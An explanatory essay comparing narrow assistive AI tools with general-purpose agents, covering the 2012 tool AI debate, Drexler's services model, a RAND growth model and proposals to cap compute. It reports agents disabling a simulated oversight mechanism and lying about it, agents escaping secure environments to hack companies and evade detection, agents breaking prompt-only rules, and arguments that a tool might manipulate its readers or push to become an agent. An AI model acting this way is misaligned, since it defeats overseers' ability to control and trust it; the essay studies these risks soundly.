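# General-purpose AI or narrow assistive tools: effects on catastrophic risk, jobs and adoption

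## What is being compared, and which risks are meant

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool that helps a person with a particular task, such as reading a mammogram, or as a general-purpose system that does many kinds of work with little supervision. Some AI researchers, economists and companies argue that building tools instead would make both catastrophe and job loss less likely.

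The reasoning about catastrophe differs from the reasoning about jobs. In her talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner (2025) said that if AI systems remain tools that people pick up and put down, the systems' own goals hardly matter, and attention can go to who uses them and for what. She does not expect this by default, because companies have strong financial reasons to build very general, very autonomous systems. On jobs, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) distinguishes AI that collaborates with workers, extending what their expertise can do, from AI that automates that expertise and makes it superfluous. The paper calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only one of the paper's five types of technological change clearly passes this test.

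The idea of machines as partners goes back at least to 1960, when the MIT computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that "human brains and computing machines will be coupled together very tightly", in a partnership able to think in ways no person could alone. Acemoglu and colleagues quote this passage as a precursor to their own proposal.

### Four choices inside one phrase

The term "narrow tool" combines four choices that developers and their customers can make separately. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, capability is how well it does them, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. The fourth choice is whether a firm uses AI for augmentation, where the worker keeps the task and becomes more productive, or for automation, where the machine takes over the task.

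In the strict sense, a tool gives a person information or options and leaves the decision and the action to that person. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a similar definition in 2012. Some writers use the word more broadly, for any AI under reliable human control. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself.

Everyday products show that a system's range, capability and autonomy can vary separately, as can whether it is sold to help workers or replace them. A route planner is narrow and very capable but not autonomous, since it only proposes a route and the driver steers. A self-driving car is nearly as narrow, but it acts alone in traffic, and a taxi company buys it to replace drivers. A chatbot that only answers questions has a wide range and little autonomy. It can discuss tax law or cookery, but its answers have no effect until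 a reader acts on them. A coding agent also has a wide range, but it can edit files and run programs itself, and its makers sell it to programmers as help.

How a tool is marketed doesn't determine how it affects workers. A route planner helps every driver who uses it, but it also makes years spent learning a city's streets less valuable. A publisher can print a chatbot's answers instead of paying a writer, even though the chatbot takes no action itself.

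Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, scored four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy and goal complexity. The last two together cover much of what people mean by capability. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity is how far the system can break a goal into parts and balance them against each other.

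| System | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, answering in text only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools such as browser control | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The grades are judgements, and newer models have replaced both language models, but the pattern does not depend on either point. The car is the most autonomous system in the group, yet it is narrower than the chatbot. It is also the one that can hit and injure people. The two language models have the same generality score, but one scores higher on the other three properties because of its reasoning and the tools it can operate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not grade whether a system assists a worker or replaces one, and they probably could not, since that depends largely on how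 an employer uses the system.

According to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), developers can set an agent's level of autonomy quite freely, as a design decision separate from its capability. The paper gives an example in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model, software tools and computer are the same at all five levels. At the first level, the user plans the research, and the agent offers search terms, summaries and lines of code along the way. At the second, the user and agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any moment. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research, while the user comments, answers questions and can pause it. At the fourth, the user only approves, and at the fifth, the user only watches.

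Autonomy in this sense also differs from how much a system is able to do. *Levels of Autonomy* describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such an agent with one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user. The distinction matters because some safety proposals apply only to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

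Researchers disagree on how to measure autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three approaches, based on the agent's performance of tasks, the agent's role towards the user, and the user's role towards the agent. Most evaluations rely on scores for finished tasks. A very able assistant and a very independent one can get the same score, so these scores are a poor guide to whether a product is still a tool.

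### Narrow models and bounded products

The usual reference for the term "general-purpose" is the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks and are not specialised for one function or domain. Narrow AI does one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess.

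The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is blurry. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose even though it works within one science, because people can adapt such models to many tasks in structural biology, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind, and designing cyclic peptides. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same definition and classes self-driving cars as narrow, although driving also involves several different tasks. Anyone who claims that narrow AI is safer has to say whether biology models count as narrow, because the claim's predictions depend on it.

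The term at the opposite end, artificial general intelligence (AGI), can also combine separate properties. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and mention neither autonomy nor jobs. OpenAI's definition, which Acemoglu and colleagues quote, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This goal combines autonomy, breadth and competition with workers, and a person can reject it because of any one of them without objecting to the others.

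*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines general-purpose AI partly by the use of such models as foundations on which developers build other AI systems. Most assistive products on sale today are built this way. A company that sells a writing aid or a help-desk assistant usually starts from a general model and restricts what customers can do with it.

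A bounded product is one whose maker has deliberately limited its tasks, permissions or outputs, whatever model runs inside. A narrow model is limited by what it has learned, so a network trained only to find tumours in mammograms cannot book a flight. The model inside an airline's support assistant may well be able to write malicious code or discuss chemistry, and only the product's limits prevent it from doing so.

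Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how well such limits hold. They distinguish general-purpose agents, such as the coding agent Claude Code, from domain-specific agents that have only the tools for a fixed job. Despite its name, Claude Code counts as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and reach the internet. Their standard example of a domain-specific agent is one that handles airline reservations, which can look up a ticket or issue a refund but cannot browse the web or run arbitrary programs.

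Even so, the airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken. The rule against this existed only in the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives, and the surrounding software did not check it. In three sets of test tasks, agents broke rules of this kind in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20% in the set that includes the airline. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary software checks could enforce 74% of the rules they analysed, while the rest still depend on the model's judgement. The checks did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

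Permissions limit a product much more firmly than instructions do, though the two kinds of product may look identical to customers. The maker of a bounded product can also widen what it does with an update, by adding a tool or removing an approval step, whereas the maker of a narrow model would have to train it to do something new. Good results from a mammogram reader are therefore weak evidence about a help-desk assistant, even if both are labelled "narrow".

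### Three kinds of risk and the evidence for each

"Safer" can refer to several harms, and the four choices bear on them differently.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself to new machines, which a customer-service chatbot has no means of doing. The argument for narrow tools is mostly that they limit opportunity, though a truly narrow model would also lack the capabilities.

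Tests of models can provide evidence of capability and propensity. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues stress that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Records of real incidents avoid that problem, and the incidents became much more serious in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. By August, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.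 In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September, Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, against instructions, and tried to evade detection.

In these events, agents acted against instructions on real networks and barriers failed, but this was not loss of control in the full sense, where there is no clear way to regain it. The most useful evidence for choosing between tools and agents would come from testing the same model as an adviser and as an agent with wide permissions, and counting how often it gets past its limits in each role.

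Misuse is harm that people do deliberately with an AI system. Because the person intends the harm, keeping a human in charge offers much less protection. The system's generality also matters less, since an attacker may need only one dangerous ability. The relevant measure is marginal risk, Bengio and colleagues' term for the increase in danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. To estimate it, researchers can test whether people given the system get further with a hazardous task than people given ordinary resources. They can also use reports of actual attacks. Where such evidence is missing, developers have had to guess. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

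Harm to workers includes lost jobs, lower pay and devalued expertise, which don't always occur together. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate devalued expertise with two imaginary products for aircraft mechanics, an occupation of 161,000 people in the United States with median pay of $79,000. One product would guide anyone, trained or not, through an inspection. The other would recommend tests and procedures to a trained technician, who would still need experience to use it. Both would keep a person working on the aircraft, but the first would make the mechanic's training and federal certificate worth far less.

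Pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Bengio and colleagues report research in which automating the expert parts of a job lowered the skill it required, which opened the job to more people and pushed down wages. Automating the novice parts raised wages but reduced the number of workers. Augmentation can also reduce employment. If an assistant lets each worker produce more but customers do not want more, the firm can manage with fewer people.

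Each harm is measured differently. For jobs, economists compare hiring and employment in occupations or firms that use AI with those that do not. For pay, they need wage data. For expertise, they can look at entry requirements and at how much more trained workers earn than untrained ones. Deskilling, the decline of a person's own ability through reliance on a tool, is a separate matter, and researchers have to take the tool away to test for it. The results that Bengio and colleagues collected up to the end of 2025 are mixed. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

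For lack of data on actual use, most of this research relies on "exposure", defined as the degree to which AI could affect an occupation's tasks, whether by augmentation or automation. A fall in employment among exposed workers therefore cannot show whether assistive tools would have prevented it. To find out, researchers would need to compare workers in the same job, some with an AI assistant and others whose employer uses the same model to take over their tasks, and track their employment and pay for long enough to see firms adjust.

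## The tool AI proposal of 2012 and the economic case for agents

Karnofsky (2012) made his case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review of a small charity that donors kept asking GiveWell about. The institute expected someone to build an AI far more intelligent than people, and wanted to work out beforehand how to give it goals compatible with human values. It called an AI with such goals "Friendly". Karnofsky declined to recommend a donation. He put the chance of disaster from switching on an AI designed to be Friendly above 90%, even if 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the institute had ignored the safer option of building AI as a tool.

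His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The scores don't depend on whether the driver follows the advice, so the program has no incentive to mislead anyone.

Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, with its likely consequences and other options that scored well, while an agent carries it out. The calculation is the same in both, so a programmer who can separate it from the step that follows can choose to display the result instead of acting on it. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same software could have listed its candidate answers with a score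 beside each.

Karnofsky considered a tool quite different from a dangerous agent locked in a box. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people deliberately. He called it a category error to say that such a program "wants" anything, and believed all this would also be true of a tool with general intelligence. People could even use such a tool to study how to build safe agents, since they could see its reasoning.

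The argument assumes that programmers can separate calculation from action and that a human reader can tell a good plan from a bad one. Karnofsky defended the first assumption at some length. Some people had objected that a program must gather data to score its options well, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool would treat its existing data as fixed and, if it needed more, would explain why and let a person decide. Others expected general AI to come from a program that rewrites itself. He answered that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. He said much less about whether the reader could judge the plans, and his critics concentrated on that assumption.

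### Plans that a reader cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied within months in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He imagined asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no player can read. He also imagined a tool that proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. People can't tell by looking whether the protein will even fold as predicted. He argued that after a dozen answers like these, the user is taking the tool's advice on faith, so displaying the plan first doesn't protect anyone.

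This objection is much weaker for advice that people can try out on a small scale than for plans they can try only once. A laboratory can make the protein and test it, as it would any candidate drug, without understanding how the tool found it.

To fix this by requiring plans that people can understand, the programmer would have to define a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies, accurately, that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A program that scored its answers by accuracy and cost could rank this answer first.

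Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, all without user approval. People mostly notice the programs that need their input because the others run out of sight. He allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the best approach, but argued that this was far from obvious and that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

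In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the danger in the software's search for a plan. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, quotes his point that dangerously "creative" plans appear only once the software is capable enough. If so, years of good experience with weaker tools are little evidence that stronger ones are safe. A capable program may also have to plan its own search, and could find that some harmful step, such as acquiring more computing power, would help. It might then take that step before displaying anything.

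Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. GPT-3 is also a problem for Karnofsky's argument, which was about programs whose scoring rule a programmer writes and can inspect. A language model has no such rule to read, so researchers would have to test the claim that it has no motive to deceive.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought nearly the whole problem lay in how the tool summarized its plans. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagined a tool asked to prevent human suffering. If it listed "kill all humans" and "cure all diseases", people would choose the cure. But a realistic plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and people would depend on the tool to explain where those steps led. If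 the designers defined a good summary as one that people will later agree was good, a plan that ends by altering people's minds until they agree would score very well. Writing the rule for summaries therefore becomes about as hard as writing the goals of a Friendly AI.

Armstrong did find that tools have one real advantage over agents. An agent could carry out a plan that began with a series of murders, but people following a tool's instructions would stop after the first one or two. The tool would therefore offer only plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. Armstrong judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent.

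The discussion under Armstrong's post showed that the two sides were describing different programs, which I would call the crux of the disagreement.

Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by what would happen if people carried them out, while Armstrong's ranks its reports by what will happen once people have read them. If asked for a sturdy bridge, Karnofsky's tool would put the sturdiest design first, even if its operators were likely to reject it. Armstrong's might put a weaker design first because they will find it appealing. Persuasive wording can therefore raise a report's rank only in Armstrong's version. Today's chatbots are closer to Armstrong's version than Karnofsky would have liked, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers.

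Armstrong (2014), in *Tools want to become agents*, added that the best plan usually makes full use of the user's resources, and that the most powerful resource is the AI itself. For almost any goal, a very capable tool's best suggestion would therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The suggestion might be buried in a complicated plan, or people might consult the tool so often that it was in effect making the decisions. One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not create a successor that carries on. Armstrong answered that an order to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. He admitted that it was still an open question how far this reasoning applies to real systems.

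### Why people would choose agents anyway

A tool can become an agent without any trickery if its users want one. Karnofsky had considered a version of this in which a team racing for power releases an agent to get ahead of its rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore research on Friendly AI, and that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Gwern expected agents to win through ordinary customer demand, because people prefer a finished job to advice about it, just as someone asking for directions would ideally be driven there.

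The main economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share *h* of the original time and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, so the whole process can never become more than twice as fast, however fast the machine gets.

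The pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the machine improves. Take an invented job that needs five hours of machine work and five hours of review:

| Machine work | Total with review | Total without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 times |
| 30 minutes | 5 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 11 times |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 101 times |

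A firm that would not drop its human reviewer to work twice as fast might well do so to work a hundred times as fast, even if the machine makes more mistakes.

The law applies to how long a single job takes. A firm concerned mainly with total output can hire more reviewers and run many jobs in parallel, although review then dominates its costs. It can also use software to check the routine rules, as Hong and colleagues did with airline agents, and leave people the decisions that need judgement. So the argument is strongest where speed is valuable, as in trading or war, and weaker where a job can wait until the next morning.

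Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. The example shows that a human partner can go from useful to harmful within a few years. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and a mistake can lose only a game. Gwern also mentions the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, where people could not work out what had gone wrong before the losses mounted. That case shows why trading firms keep people out of the loop, but also that they can lose a lot of money by doing so.

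Reviewers who rarely intervene may also lose the skill to do it well, which makes them easier to remove. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow this down, but expects the pressure to persist. Coding products have since moved from suggesting changes to making them, as this argument predicts.

Gwern also argues that agents should be better than tools at learning and inference, as well as at getting things done. An agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should at least match a tool, and it should do better wherever acting helps. In statistics, for example, a medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop early. An experiment that shifts its effort towards whatever proves hard to measure can be at least 50% more efficient than one that divides its effort evenly.

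Much of Gwern's evidence, however, depends on a very broad idea of action, which includes a neural network selecting which part of an image to process, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. All of this happens inside the computer, and Karnofsky's tool could do it too, just as Google Maps can select which routes to examine without becoming an agent.

The claim is stronger when learning requires doing something in the world, such as running an experiment, because fixed data then limit what a tool can learn. Karnofsky had allowed for this, and was willing to give a tool a few safe, pre-approved ways to collect data and to drop human review from steps that had proved reliable. These are sensible engineering choices, but they can gradually turn a tool into an agent.

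Even a tool that only gives advice can have large effects if enough people follow it. Critics, especially in Los Angeles, have repeatedly accused navigation apps of making traffic worse by sending each driver along the route that looks quickest for that driver alone. Drivers can ignore the advice, but none of them can see or correct its combined effect.

### General ability without a general agent

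Eric Drexler, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing it as a mind that pursues goals. He started from the observation that AI systems come from research and development and perform tasks for people. Because research and development is itself a collection of tasks, AI can gradually automate it. The result would be a growing range of AI services and an automated way to develop new ones.

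Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* summarize the idea: "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". A hospital, for instance, might use one service to read scans and another to plan its rotas. If it needed something new, a development service would build it. The hospital would have access to very general ability without any single system needing to be general.

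In a passage quoted in the reference article *Comprehensive AI services*, Drexler still includes agents as "a class of service-providing products" but denies that progress depends on them. This answers the argument about speed better than Karnofsky does, because a chain of services can run without a person approving every step and still contain no system with long-term aims of its own. But such a chain also gives up the safeguard Karnofsky relied on, which was that a person makes the decision.

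Drexler's model doesn't protect workers either. In the abstract of *Reframing superintelligence*, he foresees "incremental yet potentially thorough automation of human tasks". A company could replace its whole accounts department with narrow services, none of which would be an agent in the worrying sense. The model addresses catastrophic risk but leaves the problem of jobs as large as before, or larger.

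Critics doubt that the services model would solve the problem of catastrophe. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone able to build safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents, whether or not the safe version was made of tools. Drexler, whom the post quotes, does not dismiss concerns about agents and says that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The services model gives good reason to think that people could get the benefits of general AI without a general agent, but much less reason to think that nobody will build one, since owners who want a system that earns money on its own will still pay for it.

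The computer scientist Boaz Barak has made the related argument that most of the intelligence in language-model systems is in models that are not agents. On this view, an agent is such a model with a fairly thin layer around it that supplies a goal, a memory and some software tools. The example from Feng and colleagues fits this view, because it used the same model at all five levels of autonomy. If Barak is right, a person using a strong model as a tool would have most of the intelligence that an agent has, contrary to Gwern's second claim. The drawback is that turning the tool into an agent would take little work. The division between model and agent is also becoming harder to draw, because developers now train many models directly on long tasks that involve taking actions.

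### A growth model of tools and agents

None of these writers estimated how much money was at stake. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to estimate this by comparing two imaginary advanced economies that are identical in 2025 and develop separately until 2045. AI only assists people in "Tool World", while in "Agent World" it can replace them and copy itself.

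The model is a standard one from growth economics with AI added. In Tool World, output *Y* depends on the stock of machines and buildings *K*, the number of human workers *L* and the level of technology *A*:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *L*)^0.65

In Agent World, AI agents join the workforce. If there are *N* of them, and each does the work of *ω* people, the formula becomes:

*Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^0.65

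In Sytsma's model, the number of agents depends on the amount of computing hardware and how many agents each unit can run. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware each year, and the price of computing falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor. From some date between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit also rises as computing gets cheaper, to represent AI that copies itself.

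Technology improves through research, and new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, agents do research themselves, each equivalent to between 1 and 20 people. More output pays for hardware to run more agents, which produce still more output and ideas. Tool World has no such loop because its workforce grows only as fast as its population, by 0.5% to 0.7% a year.

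Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI figures, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing a random combination of values from the chosen ranges.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP was, on average, about 3.6 times as large, though Sytsma elsewhere gives the gap as "three times" and "nearly four times". Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, but only by around 0.1 points a year. Sytsma attributes these cases to inefficient agents and a shortage of computing. Another likely reason is that the formula for research in Agent World gives human researchers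 no boost from AI tools, so an economy with very few agents can do worse than one with good assistants.

Agent World's average lead in size is larger than its average lead in growth would produce, almost certainly because of extreme runs. A lead of 3.8 points a year, compounded over 20 years, makes an economy only about 2.1 times larger. To become 3.6 times larger, Agent World would have to grow by about 8.7% a year against Tool World's 2%. Compounding magnifies high growth rates, so a few very fast economies raise the average size much more than the average growth rate. In some runs Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. A single run with a thousandfold lead would add about 1 to the average ratio across 1,000 runs, and two would more than cover the difference between 2.1 and 3.6. Such a lead requires growth of about 44% every year for two decades. At the median lead of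 2.6 points, Agent World ends up roughly 1.7 times larger, which is a better guide to the typical run.

None of these figures independently supports Gwern's argument. Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising, because the model defines Tool World as an economy whose growth is limited by its human population. The model does provide an estimate of how large the economic gain might be if agents can replace people. That estimate depends most on how many agents a unit of computing can run, and Sytsma says there is no direct evidence for that number.

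The model also understates the value of tools, because it lets them raise output only by helping researchers, who make up 0.5% of the workforce at the start. The Tool World formula leaves out the gains from an assistant that helps an accountant or a nurse work faster. Yet Sytsma based the range for researchers on estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14% to 60% across various occupations. If every worker gained 14%, the same formula would give about 9% more output immediately, three times what Tool World gains from AI by 2045. Not every worker would gain that much, but the true value of tools could easily be several times what the model shows.

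Another problem in applying the result to real policy is that the equations contain no measure of generality. Tool World combines narrow systems, human control and the augmentation of workers, while Agent World combines general ability, autonomy and the replacement of workers. A large collection of Drexler's narrow services that replaced workers would count as Agent World, so the model cannot show that the growth comes from general-purpose AI.

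Sytsma also reports a threshold effect, in which economies gained little if agents made up less than a quarter of researchers but were growing much faster by 2045 if agents made up more than 90%. The report's figures for this advantage range from more than 15 percentage points a year to more than 30. Sytsma infers that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But no government in the model chooses how many agents to allow. The share of agents is high in runs where the random draw made them cheap and plentiful, which would also have made those economies grow fast. The result is therefore weak evidence against a cautious policy that permits some agents and forbids others.

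In a section on limitations, Sytsma concludes that the model's simplifications probably favour agents. Real economies will mix tools and agents. The model has no rival countries, no wars and no explicit limit on energy. It treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, although studies of current systems suggest that they complement each other, which looks more like Tool World. It also assumes that workers who lose their jobs to agents move smoothly into other work or enjoy their leisure, so it can't show whether tools would be better for workers. If a few owners received the gains, total income in Agent World could more than triple while most people became poorer.

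### Catastrophe measured in GDP

The model assumes that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This is its most important assumption for safety. In Sytsma's words, the model "has no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe", so its results describe the benefits of agents only in a world where agents are safe.

To bring risk back in, Sytsma calculated how much the safety of Tool World would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth. The result was between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. For the United States, the lower figure is about $32 trillion. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold, because preventing human extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, which does not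 change that conclusion. The case for tools is therefore strong even in a model built to show agents at their best, provided that the danger from agents is real and tools would avoid it.

A simple calculation, which is not Sytsma's, shows why GDP alone is a poor basis for the choice. Suppose agents have a probability *p* of destroying everything, which leaves a GDP of zero, and otherwise make the economy 3.6 times larger than Tool World's. A risk-neutral planner who counts only GDP in 2045 will choose agents as long as (1 − *p*) × 3.6 is greater than 1, which means accepting any chance of losing everything below 1 − 1/3.6, or about 72%.

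Hardly anyone would take that bet, because GDP doesn't measure much of what people would lose. It records the end of humanity as a year with no output, so by that measure people can lose at most one Tool World economy, while they could gain another 2.6. It leaves out the deaths, everything that would have happened after 2045, and the fact that people can recover from a recession but not from extinction.

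The 72% limit is also sensitive to its assumptions. It falls to about 40% if the typical run's 1.7 replaces the average. Sytsma's analysis also includes a planner who values each doubling of income equally. For that planner, a GDP of zero is infinitely bad, so no probability of total loss is acceptable. The same economic forecast can therefore justify accepting a 72% risk or refusing any risk, depending on how people value survival, which a growth model doesn't measure.

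The model does capture the incentive to develop agents quickly. Sytsma estimates that having agents that can copy themselves one year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP at the median, or roughly $1.4 trillion for each month gained in the United States. A single planner for the whole economy would have to weigh that gain against the full loss from a catastrophe, but a company or country that races ahead keeps much of the gain while everyone bears the loss. Karnofsky's advice to stop people from launching unsafe agents is therefore much harder to follow than it sounded in 2012. In later proposals, Anthony Aguirre and Yoshua Bengio try to specify which systems developers should not build in the first place.

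## Two proposals to keep autonomy apart from general intelligence

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building any AI system that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He is happy for companies to build systems with one of these properties, and thinks society can manage systems with two, though only with a lot of effort. He calls a system with all three "full AGI", meaning it could do essentially all human cognitive work at least as well as top experts, without help or supervision.

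Aguirre points out that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is what makes people so effective. A machine that had all three could replace a person entirely, and he doubts that anyone could predict or control what it did. A system that lacks one of them has a weakness. If it isn't autonomous, it does nothing until someone uses it. If it isn't general, it can do little outside its field, and if it isn't very intelligent, people can outwit it.

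| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car that outperforms human drivers | High | Low | High |

Aguirre's low autonomy grade for AlphaGo is debatable, because AlphaGo chooses every move without asking anyone, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it 3 out of 5. Aguirre calls it "very controllable", presumably because its moves affect only a game. He therefore seems to judge autonomy by how much a system can affect as well as how independently it acts. Two regulators could easily disagree about how autonomous the same product is.

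The test also does little to identify the risk of misuse, because an attacker can direct a system that isn't autonomous. Aguirre accepts this in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### Limits on computing and liability for developers

Aguirre wants an outright ban on superintelligence, by which he means AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. He would enforce the ban by limiting computing power, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Developers used roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train the leading models of early 2025. Under his rules, they would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second in use, and no model could exceed 10^27 FLOP in total or 10^20 FLOP per second in use.

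The limit on total computing was higher than any developer had reached at the time. The limit on computing speed is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly. By Aguirre's estimate, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 10^20 FLOP per second to solve certain puzzles as fast as a competent person, so the limit would have held it to roughly human speed on them. Producing ordinary text at human speed takes only about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, so a system at the limit could write at least ten thousand times as fast as one person, most likely by running many copies of the model.

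Aguirre admits that the limits will weaken as chips and algorithms improve. He cites research in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a model that once took 10^27 FLOP to train would take about 10^25 five years later. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to cut the limit about a hundredfold and police much smaller clusters of chips. The limit also would not have stopped anyone from building the agents that hacked into companies in 2026, unless those agents took more than 10^27 FLOP to train.

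Computing power is attractive to regulate because governments can measure it and very few companies control the supply. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre would build the rules into the hardware, much as phone makers can lock a stolen phone. A regulator could estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signed message, because no signal travels faster than light. Manufacturers could also make chips that connect only to approved chips, or that stop working unless someone keeps renewing a licence.

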